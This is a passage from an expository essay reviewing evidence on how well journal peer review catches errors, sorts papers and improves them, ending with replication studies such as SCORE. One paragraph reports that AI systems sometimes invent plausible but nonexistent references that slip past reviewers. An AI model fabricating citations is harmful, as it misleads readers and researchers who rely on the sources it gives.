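The *BMJ* later ran a larger experiment to see whether training would help, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published reports of randomized trials on ways of organizing clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each report. Of the 1,256 reviewers they considered, just under half were eligible and agreed to take part, and the main analysis included 607. The reviewers were unpaid, had three weeks for each paper, and knew that the papers were part of a study.

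All the reviewers examined the first paper. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got no training. They reviewed the second paper two to three months later, and the third paper about six months after that. Some reviewers dropped out, and according to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 examined each paper.

A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reported that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The later averages may slightly overstate how well reviewers did, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Researchers repeated the test with AI models in 2026.

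Reviewers caught biased randomization more often than any other error. In a randomized trial, chance alone should decide who gets which treatment. If the staff of the imaginary sleep trial could see the next assignment, they might delay enrolling a poor sleeper until the next place was in the control group. The walkers would then sleep longer than the controls even if walking did nothing. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those concerning the context of a study.

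Training had a small effect on the number of major errors found:

| Group | First paper (before training) | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 2.6 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Self-taught | about 2.6 | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | about 2.6 | 2.96 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more error than untrained ones. On the third, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for first-paper scores and the number of comparisons. Of the workshop attendees who gave an opinion, 81% thought their reviews would improve.

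Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of self-taught reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained ones. On the third, it was 91% and 74%. Trained reviewers did not spend more time on their reviews, which took a little under two hours on average. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although the results varied a good deal between trials.

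### Whether reviewers stop at a fatal flaw

The main objection to these counts is that reviewers may notice more than they write down. Revision can't fix a trial with biased randomization, so a busy reviewer might point out the bias, recommend rejection and stop. Greenhalgh, who had listed only three flaws in the eight-error paper, was sure many other reviewers would have done the same. Smith replied that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. He also said that some of the planted errors concerned interpretation, which Greenhalgh had accused the journal of neglecting.

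Schroter and colleagues raised the same possibility about their own trial, and it can be partly tested using the reviewers' recommendations. If stopping early explained the low counts, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors than those who thought the paper could be saved, because authors who are going to revise a paper need to know everything that is wrong with it. But in the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who rejected the papers found more errors than those who did not. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who asked for a revision 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%. Consistent with this pattern, trained reviewers rejected the second paper more often and also listed more errors.

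None of this shows how many errors the rejecting reviewers noticed but left out. Someone who notices few errors is unlikely to reject a paper, so the reviewers who did not recommend rejection may have been the less observant ones. But they made up roughly a third of reviewers on the first *BMJ* paper, which was so bad that rejection was the most appropriate verdict, and they had not stopped listing errors because they had already decided to reject it. The same is true of the reviewers who reported none of the eight weaknesses in the earlier experiment, unless they had found another fatal flaw that nobody planted. Greenhalgh's own report listed three flaws, which would have raised the average of two if they were among the planted ones. Stopping early therefore makes the detection rate look somewhat worse than it is, but it cannot account for most of the misses.

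An editor who only has to decide whether to publish a paper does not need a full list of its errors. If two thirds of reviewers would reject a paper like the test papers, and they judge independently, at least one of two reviewers will reject it 89% of the time. However, the test papers were much worse than what *BMJ* reviewers normally receive. A reviewer who has an independent 29% chance of finding each major error will find at least one of nine about 95% of the time, but if the paper has only one, she will find it 29% of the time.

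### What several reviewers find together

A journal's two or three reviewers should together find more than one of them does alone. If each finds a given error with probability 0.29, and they err independently, the probability that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.29)ⁿ.

This gives 50% for two reviewers and 64% for three. With ten, it would be 97%.

The calculation treats every error as equally hard to find. In practice, some errors are obvious to most reviewers and others to almost nobody, so additional reviewers mostly find the obvious ones again. Suppose three of nine errors are easy, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each one, while the other six are hard, with a 14% chance each. A single reviewer still finds 29% of the errors on average, but each additional reviewer adds less.

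| Number of reviewers | Share found if all errors are equally hard | Share found if three are easy and six are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 85% |

Three reviewers would catch nearly all the easy errors in this example but only 36% of the hard ones.

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 readers a published paper on a stem cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to check its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The researchers had not planted any errors. The trial paper gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. It listed a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 as a change of −29.3. It also reported later examinations of patients who had already died or dropped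 out.

The paper contained 39 discrepancies, and readers missed 95% of them on average. Most readers (62%) found none, one found 26, and 82% missed even the most visible discrepancy. If all 39 had been equally noticeable, the chance of all 260 readers missing any given one would have been about four in a million. Yet no reader noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a heart failure severity scale that has no negative values.

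Half of these readers were medical students, and half of those who reported their time spent 20 minutes or less on the task, so they were not equivalent to a journal's reviewers. But experience helped only modestly, since readers who had published research and took at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. The readers also didn't have to give a verdict, so they had no reason to stop once they had found enough to condemn the paper. The paper had already been through peer review. After critics complained, it went through a second statistical review, and the journal let it stand.

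Reviewers resemble one another in other ways that the calculation doesn't include. They read the same text, usually without the raw data, so they all miss errors visible only in the data. If everyone in a field accepts a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing, a third reviewer from that field will probably accept it too.

Reviewers can also share a preference for certain results. In a trial that EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* summarizes, Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of an invented trial report, one with a positive main result and one in which the treatments did not differ. Both had the same methods section and the same planted errors. Among the 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals who returned a review, those given the positive version found 0.41 errors on average, and those given the no-difference version found 0.85. Reviewers also scored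 the identical methods section higher when the result was positive, and 97% recommended publishing that version, compared with 80% for the other. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the gap in recommendations was clear at one journal, where only 71% endorsed the no-difference version, but was not statistically significant at the other (97% against 90%).

A preference for positive results makes reviewers less critical of findings that may be false positives, and adding a second reviewer with the same preference will not correct this.

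Okike and colleagues sent 119 reviewers at an orthopaedic journal a manuscript with five subtle errors, either with or without the names of prestigious authors. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not, but both groups found the same number of errors. The average was less than one of the five, according to ACSH's *Bias Found; Prestigious Scientists Publish Papers More Easily*.

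### What gets past review in real manuscripts

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones authors make themselves. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, avoided this problem by comparing the first submitted and final versions of 93 trial reports from 2012. The reports came from BMC series journals, which publish every version along with the reviewers' comments. A typical manuscript had two reviewers, two rounds of review, and about five months between its first and last versions.

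Hopewell and colleagues checked whether trial reports included information that readers need to judge a trial. Of the 59 reports that initially didn't say whether staff could foresee the next patient's assignment, 9 (about 15%) added this information during review. Of the 46 that didn't say how the random sequence was generated, 11 (24%) added it. More than half of the final reports did not adequately give the results for the trial's main outcomes.

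Researchers who do not describe how they randomized may still have done it properly, but readers cannot tell whether the randomization was biased. The study also covers only accepted manuscripts, so it leaves out any that were rejected because of reviewers' criticisms, and most comments from the academic editors were unavailable.

Most changes that reviewers requested improved the reports. In 27 cases, authors toned down their conclusions to fit the results. In 15 cases, however, authors added analyses at a reviewer's request without telling readers that the analyses were unplanned. Such analyses can produce false positives, so these requests may have introduced errors.

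*Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ* reports a more favourable result. Arthur read the review files of 12 articles from July 2021 and rated how well reviewers, editors and authors had dealt with errors in the studies. The median score was 4.5 out of 5. The scores are one person's judgment of published articles, and they cannot show what the reviewers missed because there was no independent list of the articles' errors.

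Some journals may accept papers without having them reviewed. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon, writing for *Science*, submitted versions of a fabricated and deeply flawed paper to 304 open-access journals under invented names and institutions. Grens's *Fake Paper Exposes Failed Peer Review* reports that 157 of them accepted it. Many of the journals showed no sign of having sent the paper to reviewers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers find errors, but it shows that an outsider cannot take a journal's word that reviewers have read a paper. Bohannon did not test subscription journals, so his results do not show whether open-access journals are worse.

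More recent evidence comes from fabricated references, which anyone can detect by searching for the cited work. AI systems sometimes invent these references, with plausible authors and titles. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports two counts by a team at Columbia University. The first, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered papers in PubMed, a database of medical and life sciences research. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 contained fabricated references, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The second, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered 21.6 million citations in 500,000 papers from science, engineering and computer science. The rate in those papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first three months of 2026.

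These counts do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how often reviewers and editors stopped manuscripts with invented references. More than 99% of papers had no invented references. The rise may reflect more invented references in submissions rather than less careful reviewing. Still, each of these papers passed review even though a search of a minute or two per reference would have exposed the problem. This is probably because reviewers look up few of a paper's references and would have to check dozens to find the two or three that do not exist.

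### What raises detection

Asking reviewers to check more is unlikely to help if they overlook things because they already have too much to check. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomized trials in which journals asked reviewers to check whether authors had reported certain items. The published articles were not substantially more complete. The researchers suggested that reviewers may have been too busy to follow further instructions, or may have known the guidelines no better than the authors did. Reviewers may also have pointed out missing items, but the authors may not have responded.

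Giving the job to an additional reviewer has worked better. *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* (2007) reports a randomized trial in which adding a statistical reviewer to the usual clinical ones improved the manuscripts. Hopewell and colleagues cite a second randomized trial that also found a benefit. An extra review that only checks whether a manuscript is missing items listed in reporting guidelines might bring small improvements, though *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* calls the evidence inconclusive. These trials measured manuscript quality, so they do not show how many errors a statistician would find.

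Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, measured both detection and false alarms. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial and trained them online. Each then assessed one manuscript, using a checklist that broke eight reporting requirements into specific yes-or-no questions. The junior researchers also compared the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance, since authors who switch outcomes after seeing the data can pick one that happened to come out positive. Chauvin and colleagues then compared these assessments with the journal reviewers' reports on the same manuscripts, using the judgment of two experienced specialists as the standard.

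| | Junior researchers with checklist | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported items detected | 86% | 20% |
| Adequately reported items wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes detected | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The usual reviewers flagged adequate items about as often as inadequate ones, so an editor could not tell from their complaints which items were incomplete. Judging them this way is partly unfair, because they had to assess a whole paper without this checklist. If half of 100 items are incomplete, the usual reviewers would correctly flag 10 and wrongly flag 11 or 12, while the junior researchers would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 19 or 20. Using the checklist therefore produces more false alarms, but a larger share of the flags are correct.

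The checklist leads to more false accusations when reviewers look for switched outcomes. If 30 of 100 trials had switched their main outcome, the usual reviewers would catch about three and wrongly accuse one or two. With the checklist, the junior researchers would catch 18 and wrongly accuse 16. Someone would have to check all 34 before an editor confronted any authors. That may be worth the effort, since comparing a paper with a public register is quick and the usual reviewers would miss about 27 of the 30. But a checklist can only find problems its designers thought of, and it would not have revealed a mistaken assumption about the disease.

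### A trial that could settle the matter

Nobody has yet measured how often reviewers catch a single serious error in an otherwise ordinary submission, though this is what readers of a peer-reviewed paper most need to know. Journals could measure it by asking authors for permission to alter copies of their manuscripts. Some copies would contain one serious error, some would contain the same error and eight others, and the rest would contain no planted errors. Editors would randomly assign the copies to reviewers who had agreed to occasional tests but did not know which papers were tests.

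If reviewers stop once they have found a fatal flaw, they should report a given error more often when it is the only one in the paper than when there are eight others. After receiving each report, editors could also ask the reviewer whether she had noticed anything that she left out. The unaltered copies would show how often reviewers object to things that are not wrong and how often they reject sound work. Both figures are needed to calculate how much a reviewer's approval should raise a reader's confidence. Independent specialists would have to judge unexpected objections, because even the unaltered papers will contain some of their authors' own errors.

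A second comparison could test whether a statistician or a checklist helps reviewers find errors. A journal would need about 160 manuscripts in each group, out of the thousands a large journal receives each year, to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 45% with 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. The comparison would also have to include fields such as economics, chemistry and computer science, because nearly all the existing experiments used reports of clinical trials.

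Recruiting participants may be harder than finding the manuscripts. After the 1998 *BMJ* experiment, a few reviewers felt tricked and wrote angry letters. *The present and future of peer review* lists other obstacles to randomized trials of this kind, including resistance from scientists who dislike auditing and the risk that people behave differently when they know about the experiment. The journals that volunteer may also be unusually careful, in which case their reviewers would do better than those at other journals.

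## Whether review sorts papers reliably and improves them

Reviewers who miss most of the errors in a paper may still see that it is weak. About two thirds of the *BMJ*'s reviewers recommended rejecting the first test paper, although on average they had found fewer than three of its nine major errors. Reviewers can also help authors improve a paper that deserves publication. Researchers have tested how reliably reviewers sort papers by sending the same paper to separate groups of reviewers and by following rejected papers to other journals. They have tested whether review improves papers by comparing manuscripts before and after review.

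### How often reviewers agree

If reviewers respond to the quality of a paper, two of them should usually reach the same verdict. The percentage of papers on which they agree is a misleading measure, because reviewers who reject most papers will often agree by luck. If two reviewers each reject 70 of 100 papers at random, they will agree on about 58 of them (49 rejections and 9 acceptances). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

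kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper.

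*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17 and the average intraclass correlation was 0.34. At a kappa of 0.17, the two reviewers above would agree on 65 papers instead of 58. Real agreement may be even lower. Small studies reported more agreement than large ones, which suggests that small studies with low agreement often went unpublished. Agreement did not differ noticeably between disciplines.

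Averaging several reviewers helps. If a single score has a reliability of 0.34, the average of n independent scores has a reliability of

n × 0.34 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.34).

That gives 0.51 for two reviewers, 0.61 for three and 0.76 for six. In *The effectiveness of journal peer review*, Fletcher and Fletcher warn editors against counting votes, since even a unanimous verdict means little with fewer than six reviewers. Five people tossing coins would all get the same result about 6% of the time, and six people about 3%.

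### Why low agreement need not mean poor judgment

Editors often choose reviewers who will look for different things. For a paper on heart failure, Fletcher and Fletcher suggest one expert on the disease and another on randomized trials. The heart specialist might recommend acceptance because the treatment is promising, and the trial expert might recommend rejection because too many patients dropped out. Both could be right, and the editor learns more from them than from two heart specialists who agree. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who regarded too much agreement as a sign that some reviewers were redundant.

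Reviewers seem to notice different things. According to a study that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, the comments of two human reviewers overlapped by 28.6% for papers submitted to *Nature* journals and by 35.3% for papers at a machine learning conference. But the comments of reviewers with identical expertise would also overlap little if each reviewer missed most of what there was to find.

Differences in expertise may explain only a small part of the disagreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. It tested whether agreement depended on the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, among other things, and found that most of the effects were small. Reviewers of papers may behave differently. Differences in expertise also can't justify disagreement between whole panels,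 because each panel is supposed to bring the different kinds of expertise together.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether separate review committees agree about the same papers. In 2014, its program chairs sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees, each with at least three reviewers per paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment, which the 2021 chairs ran without telling the committees.

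| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Share expected if committees drew lots | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee refused | 49% | 51% |
| Share expected if committees drew lots | 75% | 77% |

If NeurIPS had repeated its review with a different committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The committees still agreed much more than they would have by chance, with a kappa of about one third in both years. That is twice the pooled figure for single reviewers, as one would expect of groups that combine several opinions.

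The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 they could recommend outstanding papers for a talk or other special notice. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that decisions would be more arbitrary if the conference were more selective.

The committees at the 2021 conference seem to have disagreed mostly about how good or interesting a paper was, rather than about whether it contained an error. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Of the 203 papers that split the committees, the chairs rejected four for that reason. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. When the chairs surveyed the people who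 had led the committees, 48% of responses described the paper as borderline, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% preferred the other committee's. In some cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof or methodological flaw that the other had missed. The experiment cannot reveal errors that both committees overlooked.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions specific to individual reviewers. The true share may be higher, because if it were half, the average scores that two committees of three reviewers gave the same papers should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have moved their scores closer together after discussing a paper, which would hide some of their original disagreement.

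Two committees can agree with each other and still judge papers wrongly. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree perfectly. They prefer inconsistent mistakes to consistent ones, because consistent mistakes could shut out a whole type of paper.

### Famous and unknown authors

A famous name can consistently bias reviewers in a paper's favor. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Peters and Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, each from a different leading psychology journal. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized an article. Nine articles went through review again, and the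 journals rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws".

The economist Blattman, in *Science fails us again (or, how consistent is the peer review process?)*, mocked the small sample of nine articles with 18 reviewers between them. The experiment also had no control group of articles resubmitted under their authors' real names, so it can't separate the effect of the names from ordinary inconsistency. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had rejected articles at random at that rate, the chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine would have been 44%. If they had been as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, the chance would have been only about 2%. So either the psychology journals were much less consistent than those committees, or something else counted against the articles, perhaps the unknown names or the fact that the findings were no longer new.

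*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided these problems by sending one new manuscript to many reviewers. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it and received 534 reports. The fairest comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, because the name could not have influenced their decision to take part.

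| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had read the same text. This study used one manuscript at one journal, with an unusually famous author. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of a computer science conference where reviewers who could see the names also favoured famous authors and authors from prestigious companies. The odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high for famous authors and 2.10 times as high for authors from prestigious companies.

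A good track record is evidence of good work, and Goldman listed track records among the evidence a novice can use. One could defend these reviewers for that reason. But a novice can see the author's name without a reviewer's help, so if the reviewer's approval partly reflects that name, a reader who counts both the name and the approval is counting some of the evidence twice.

Critics have also accused reviewers of punishing originality. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on Peters and Ceci, offered authors a sarcastic formula for getting published, which included not challenging existing beliefs and not obtaining surprising results. However, *Is novel research worth doing?* used recent data from 49 journals and found no strong association between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. In physics, reviewers slightly favoured papers that were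 both novel and conventional.

### What became of rejected papers

Later citations of rejected papers offer another test of reviewers' judgment. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and 757 of the rejected papers later appeared elsewhere. On average, accepted papers received more citations, and papers with lower review scores received fewer. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

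Among the papers that reached print, the rejected ones outnumbered the accepted ones by twelve to one, so even if the journals' decisions had been unrelated to later citations, the 14 most cited papers would still all have been rejected ones about a third of the time. The result shows that the journals were not especially good at spotting the most influential work, but it doesn't show that they rejected that work because it was unusual. Siler and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected papers may have suited specialist journals better.

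The average difference is hard to interpret too, because a paper in a famous journal attracts readers whatever its quality. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) reduced this problem by comparing each rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it. The rejected papers received on average 40% as many citations as the median paper there, so the journals that rejected them had detected a real difference between papers.

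Reviewers and editors seem better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Among papers rejected by NeurIPS in 2014, those with higher scores were later cited somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22). Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was close to zero, perhaps partly because they all had fairly high scores. In a study of the *BMJ* presented at the Peer Review Congress, accepted papers had a median of 12 citations and rejected papers had a median of 5. Ten editors predicted which of several citation categories each paper would fall into, but nine of them were right no more than half the time.

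Citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. None of these studies shows how many unsound papers the journals rejected. Rejected papers can also be submitted elsewhere. In the earlier example, a journal accepts 90% of sound papers and 45% of unsound ones, so acceptance doubles the odds that a paper is sound. If authors try up to three such journals, 99.9% of sound papers and 83% of unsound ones will be published, and publication then raises those odds by only a fifth. This assumes that authors don't correct their papers between submissions, but review is also meant to improve papers.

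### Manuscripts before and after review

Goodman and colleagues (1994) compared manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine* with their published versions. Fletcher and Fletcher report that 33 of the study's 34 measures of quality improved. The largest improvements were in the discussion of limitations, generalization from the results, the use of confidence intervals and the tone of the conclusions. The weakest manuscripts improved the most.

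These improvements are in how the research is reported. A better discussion of limitations helps readers, but it doesn't repair a badly designed trial. The comparison also combined the effects of reviewers, editors and statisticians with changes the authors made on their own. An experiment has to vary one contribution alone to measure its effect. The randomized trial in *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* did this by adding a statistical reviewer for some manuscripts, and found that the extra reviewer helped. Two people who did not know which manuscripts had the extra reviewer scored 115 manuscripts on Goodman's scale, before and after review. But the trial can't show what the usual reviewers add, because every manuscript had them.

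Preprints offer a larger supply of unreviewed papers. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro et al., 2020) scored papers on how much of the necessary information they reported, and published versions averaged about five percentage points higher than their preprints. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared the preprint and published versions of abstracts from the first months of COVID-19. The conclusions changed in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes were not substantive.

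Conclusions may stay the same after review because unreviewed papers are nearly as reliable as reviewed ones, as supporters of preprints can argue, or because reviewers miss the errors, which the planted-error experiments suggest they often do. The comparisons also leave out preprints that no journal published, and the worst papers are probably among them. Some of the preprints that were compared may already have benefited from review at a journal that rejected them.

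*Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* (Jefferson, Rudin and colleagues, 2007), a Cochrane review, which is a type of systematic review that doctors widely trust, found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. Jefferson and colleagues warned against concluding from this that review does not work, as people citing the paper sometimes do, and called for a large research program to find out. Most of the studies they found tested details, such as hiding authors' names, and a journal that reviews every paper has no unreviewed papers to compare them with. The finding is also old, because their database searches stopped in June 2004.

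Later experiments have mostly continued to test details. In a 2025 trial that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, a machine learning conference offered randomly selected reviewers AI feedback on their draft reviews. Raters who did not know which reviews had received feedback judged the revised ones to be better and longer. This does not show whether the papers improved as a result.

### Care taken in expectation of review

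Peer review might do much of its good before any reviewer reads the manuscript. Authors who expect critical readers may recheck their calculations, run another control experiment or drop a claim they cannot support. Fletcher and Fletcher make the related claim that taking part in peer review reinforces ethical standards in research.

Deterrence of this kind can work even if reviewers miss most errors. Suppose an author suspects a mistake that would take two days to check, and a rejection would mean 20 days of extra work. Checking is worthwhile if reviewers have more than a 10% chance of finding the mistake and rejecting the paper because of it. The average reviewer's 29% detection rate for major errors could be enough. But deterrence cannot prevent mistakes that authors don't suspect, and authors who know that reviewers seldom see raw data may be careful only with what reviewers can see.

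The studies described so far cannot measure this effect. Goodman compared submitted manuscripts with their published versions, but the authors wrote both for a journal that used reviewers. Any extra care they took because they expected review would have improved both versions equally, so the comparison would not show it. The same is true of preprints that the authors also meant to send to a journal. At NeurIPS, both committees read the same papers, and the authors expected review.

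Comparisons of papers before and after review understate its benefit if authors take more care because they expect to be reviewed. They could also overstate the benefit if some authors submit careless drafts and rely on reviewers to find the problems. Ending review before publication, as some critics propose, would still leave authors some reason to be careful, because they would expect criticism from readers. The question is how much more care they take when they know someone must approve the paper first.

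### Measuring sorting, improvement and deterrence

To find out whether review separates sound papers from unsound ones, a journal could choose 300 submissions at random and give independent analysts the data and code for all of them, including those it rejects. The analysts would judge whether each paper's main claim holds up, without knowing the journal's decision. If they judged 100 papers unsound, and the journal had accepted 30% of the sound papers and 15% of the unsound ones, the study would have a more than 80% chance of detecting the difference.

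Testing whether review improves papers would require a comparison group of authors who revise without it. A journal could randomly assign manuscripts either to ordinary review or to a two-month wait, after which authors submit a version they have revised on their own. Analysts would then compare the two groups' papers for errors in the research and gaps in the reporting. The journal could review the second group's papers afterwards, so that every author could still get an ordinary decision.

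To measure review's deterrent effect, a trial has to randomly assign authors before they write anything. A research funder with its own publishing platform could tell some grant holders that reviewers must approve their papers, and tell others that the platform will publish whatever they submit. Analysts would compare the two groups' first drafts, before any reviewer had seen them. The grant holders would have to agree not to send the same work to an ordinary journal, because otherwise both groups would still be writing for reviewers.

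## How often published findings replicate, and what a failure shows

Reviewers judge a study from its write-up, so they cannot tell whether its result would recur in new data. Other researchers have tested this by repeating published studies in large batches. The largest batch comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department. Its main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. About half of the findings replicated, and the typical effect shrank to less than half its published size. The failures are harder to interpret, because replication can fail for a true finding and succeed for a false one.

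### The SCORE replications

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Every claim was a positive result, usually with a p-value below 0.05.

The programme drew its papers at random, but which ones were replicated depended on whether a team had the skills, money and interest to do it. Teams started replications of 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. The sample therefore probably includes few studies that take years or need rare equipment. Tyner and colleagues could not say whether such studies replicate more or less often than studies that are easier to repeat.

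Each team wrote a plan for a fair test of the original claim and registered it before starting. Independent reviewers commented on the plan, as did at least one of the original authors if any agreed to. The teams collected new data for 98 papers and, for the other 66, found existing data that the original authors had not used. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, so small samples explain few of the failures unless the published effects were overestimated.

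Tyner and colleagues counted a claim as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims (55%) replicated. Some papers supplied many claims, and the rate falls to 49% if each paper counts once. For another 40% of papers, the replications found no significant effect, and for 10% they found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

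The teams found 16 such reversals, but chance should have produced only about four even if all 164 original findings had been false. Some replications must therefore have differed from the originals in more than luck, perhaps in population, date or method.

The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. If the correlation between homework and grades were 0.25, homework would account for about 6% of the variation in grades, compared with 1% if it were 0.10. Economics had the lowest replication rate (42.5%) and education the highest (63%). But only 13 papers were from education, and chance could easily explain differences of this size.

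### Thirteen ways to count a success

Statistical significance is only one way to decide whether a finding replicated. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined effect is significant. Pooling favours success because half of the evidence is the original result, which was included because it was positive. The lowest rates come from criteria that require the original and new estimates to agree in size.

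The same pair of studies can pass one criterion for replication and fail another. Suppose the original correlation was 0.25, and a replication with 545 participants finds 0.15. With its margin of error, the new estimate ranges from about 0.07 to 0.23. That range excludes zero, so the replication succeeds if the criterion is statistical significance, but it also excludes 0.25, so the replication fails if the criterion is agreement with the original estimate.

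Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that a replication should test the original study's claim, which is usually that an effect exists in a certain direction. If the original authors also treated the effect's size as part of the claim, he thinks replicators should also test whether the size differs meaningfully. He considers the other eleven criteria legitimate statistics that answer different questions. His two criteria still give two answers, since about half of the SCORE findings kept their direction while the typical effect lost more than half its size.

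Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, object to classifying replications as successes or failures at all. Two replications with nearly identical estimates can be classified differently if one falls just short of statistical significance. Two studies that agree may also have made the same mistake.

Alongi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented pairs of studies. In the first pair, a precise study finds a large effect and a noisy one finds an effect near zero. In the second, two noisy studies find similar moderate effects. Most people would say that the first finding failed to replicate and the second replicated. But Alongi and colleagues estimate an 81% probability that the underlying effect exceeds a chosen minimum for the first pair, and 80% for the second. They propose reporting such probabilities alongside a separate measure of how well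 the studies agree.

### Errors in the original data and analysis

A failed replication does not show whether the first study or the second went wrong. Checking published numbers against the original data avoids this problem, because a number that does not follow from the data is an error whatever a later study finds.

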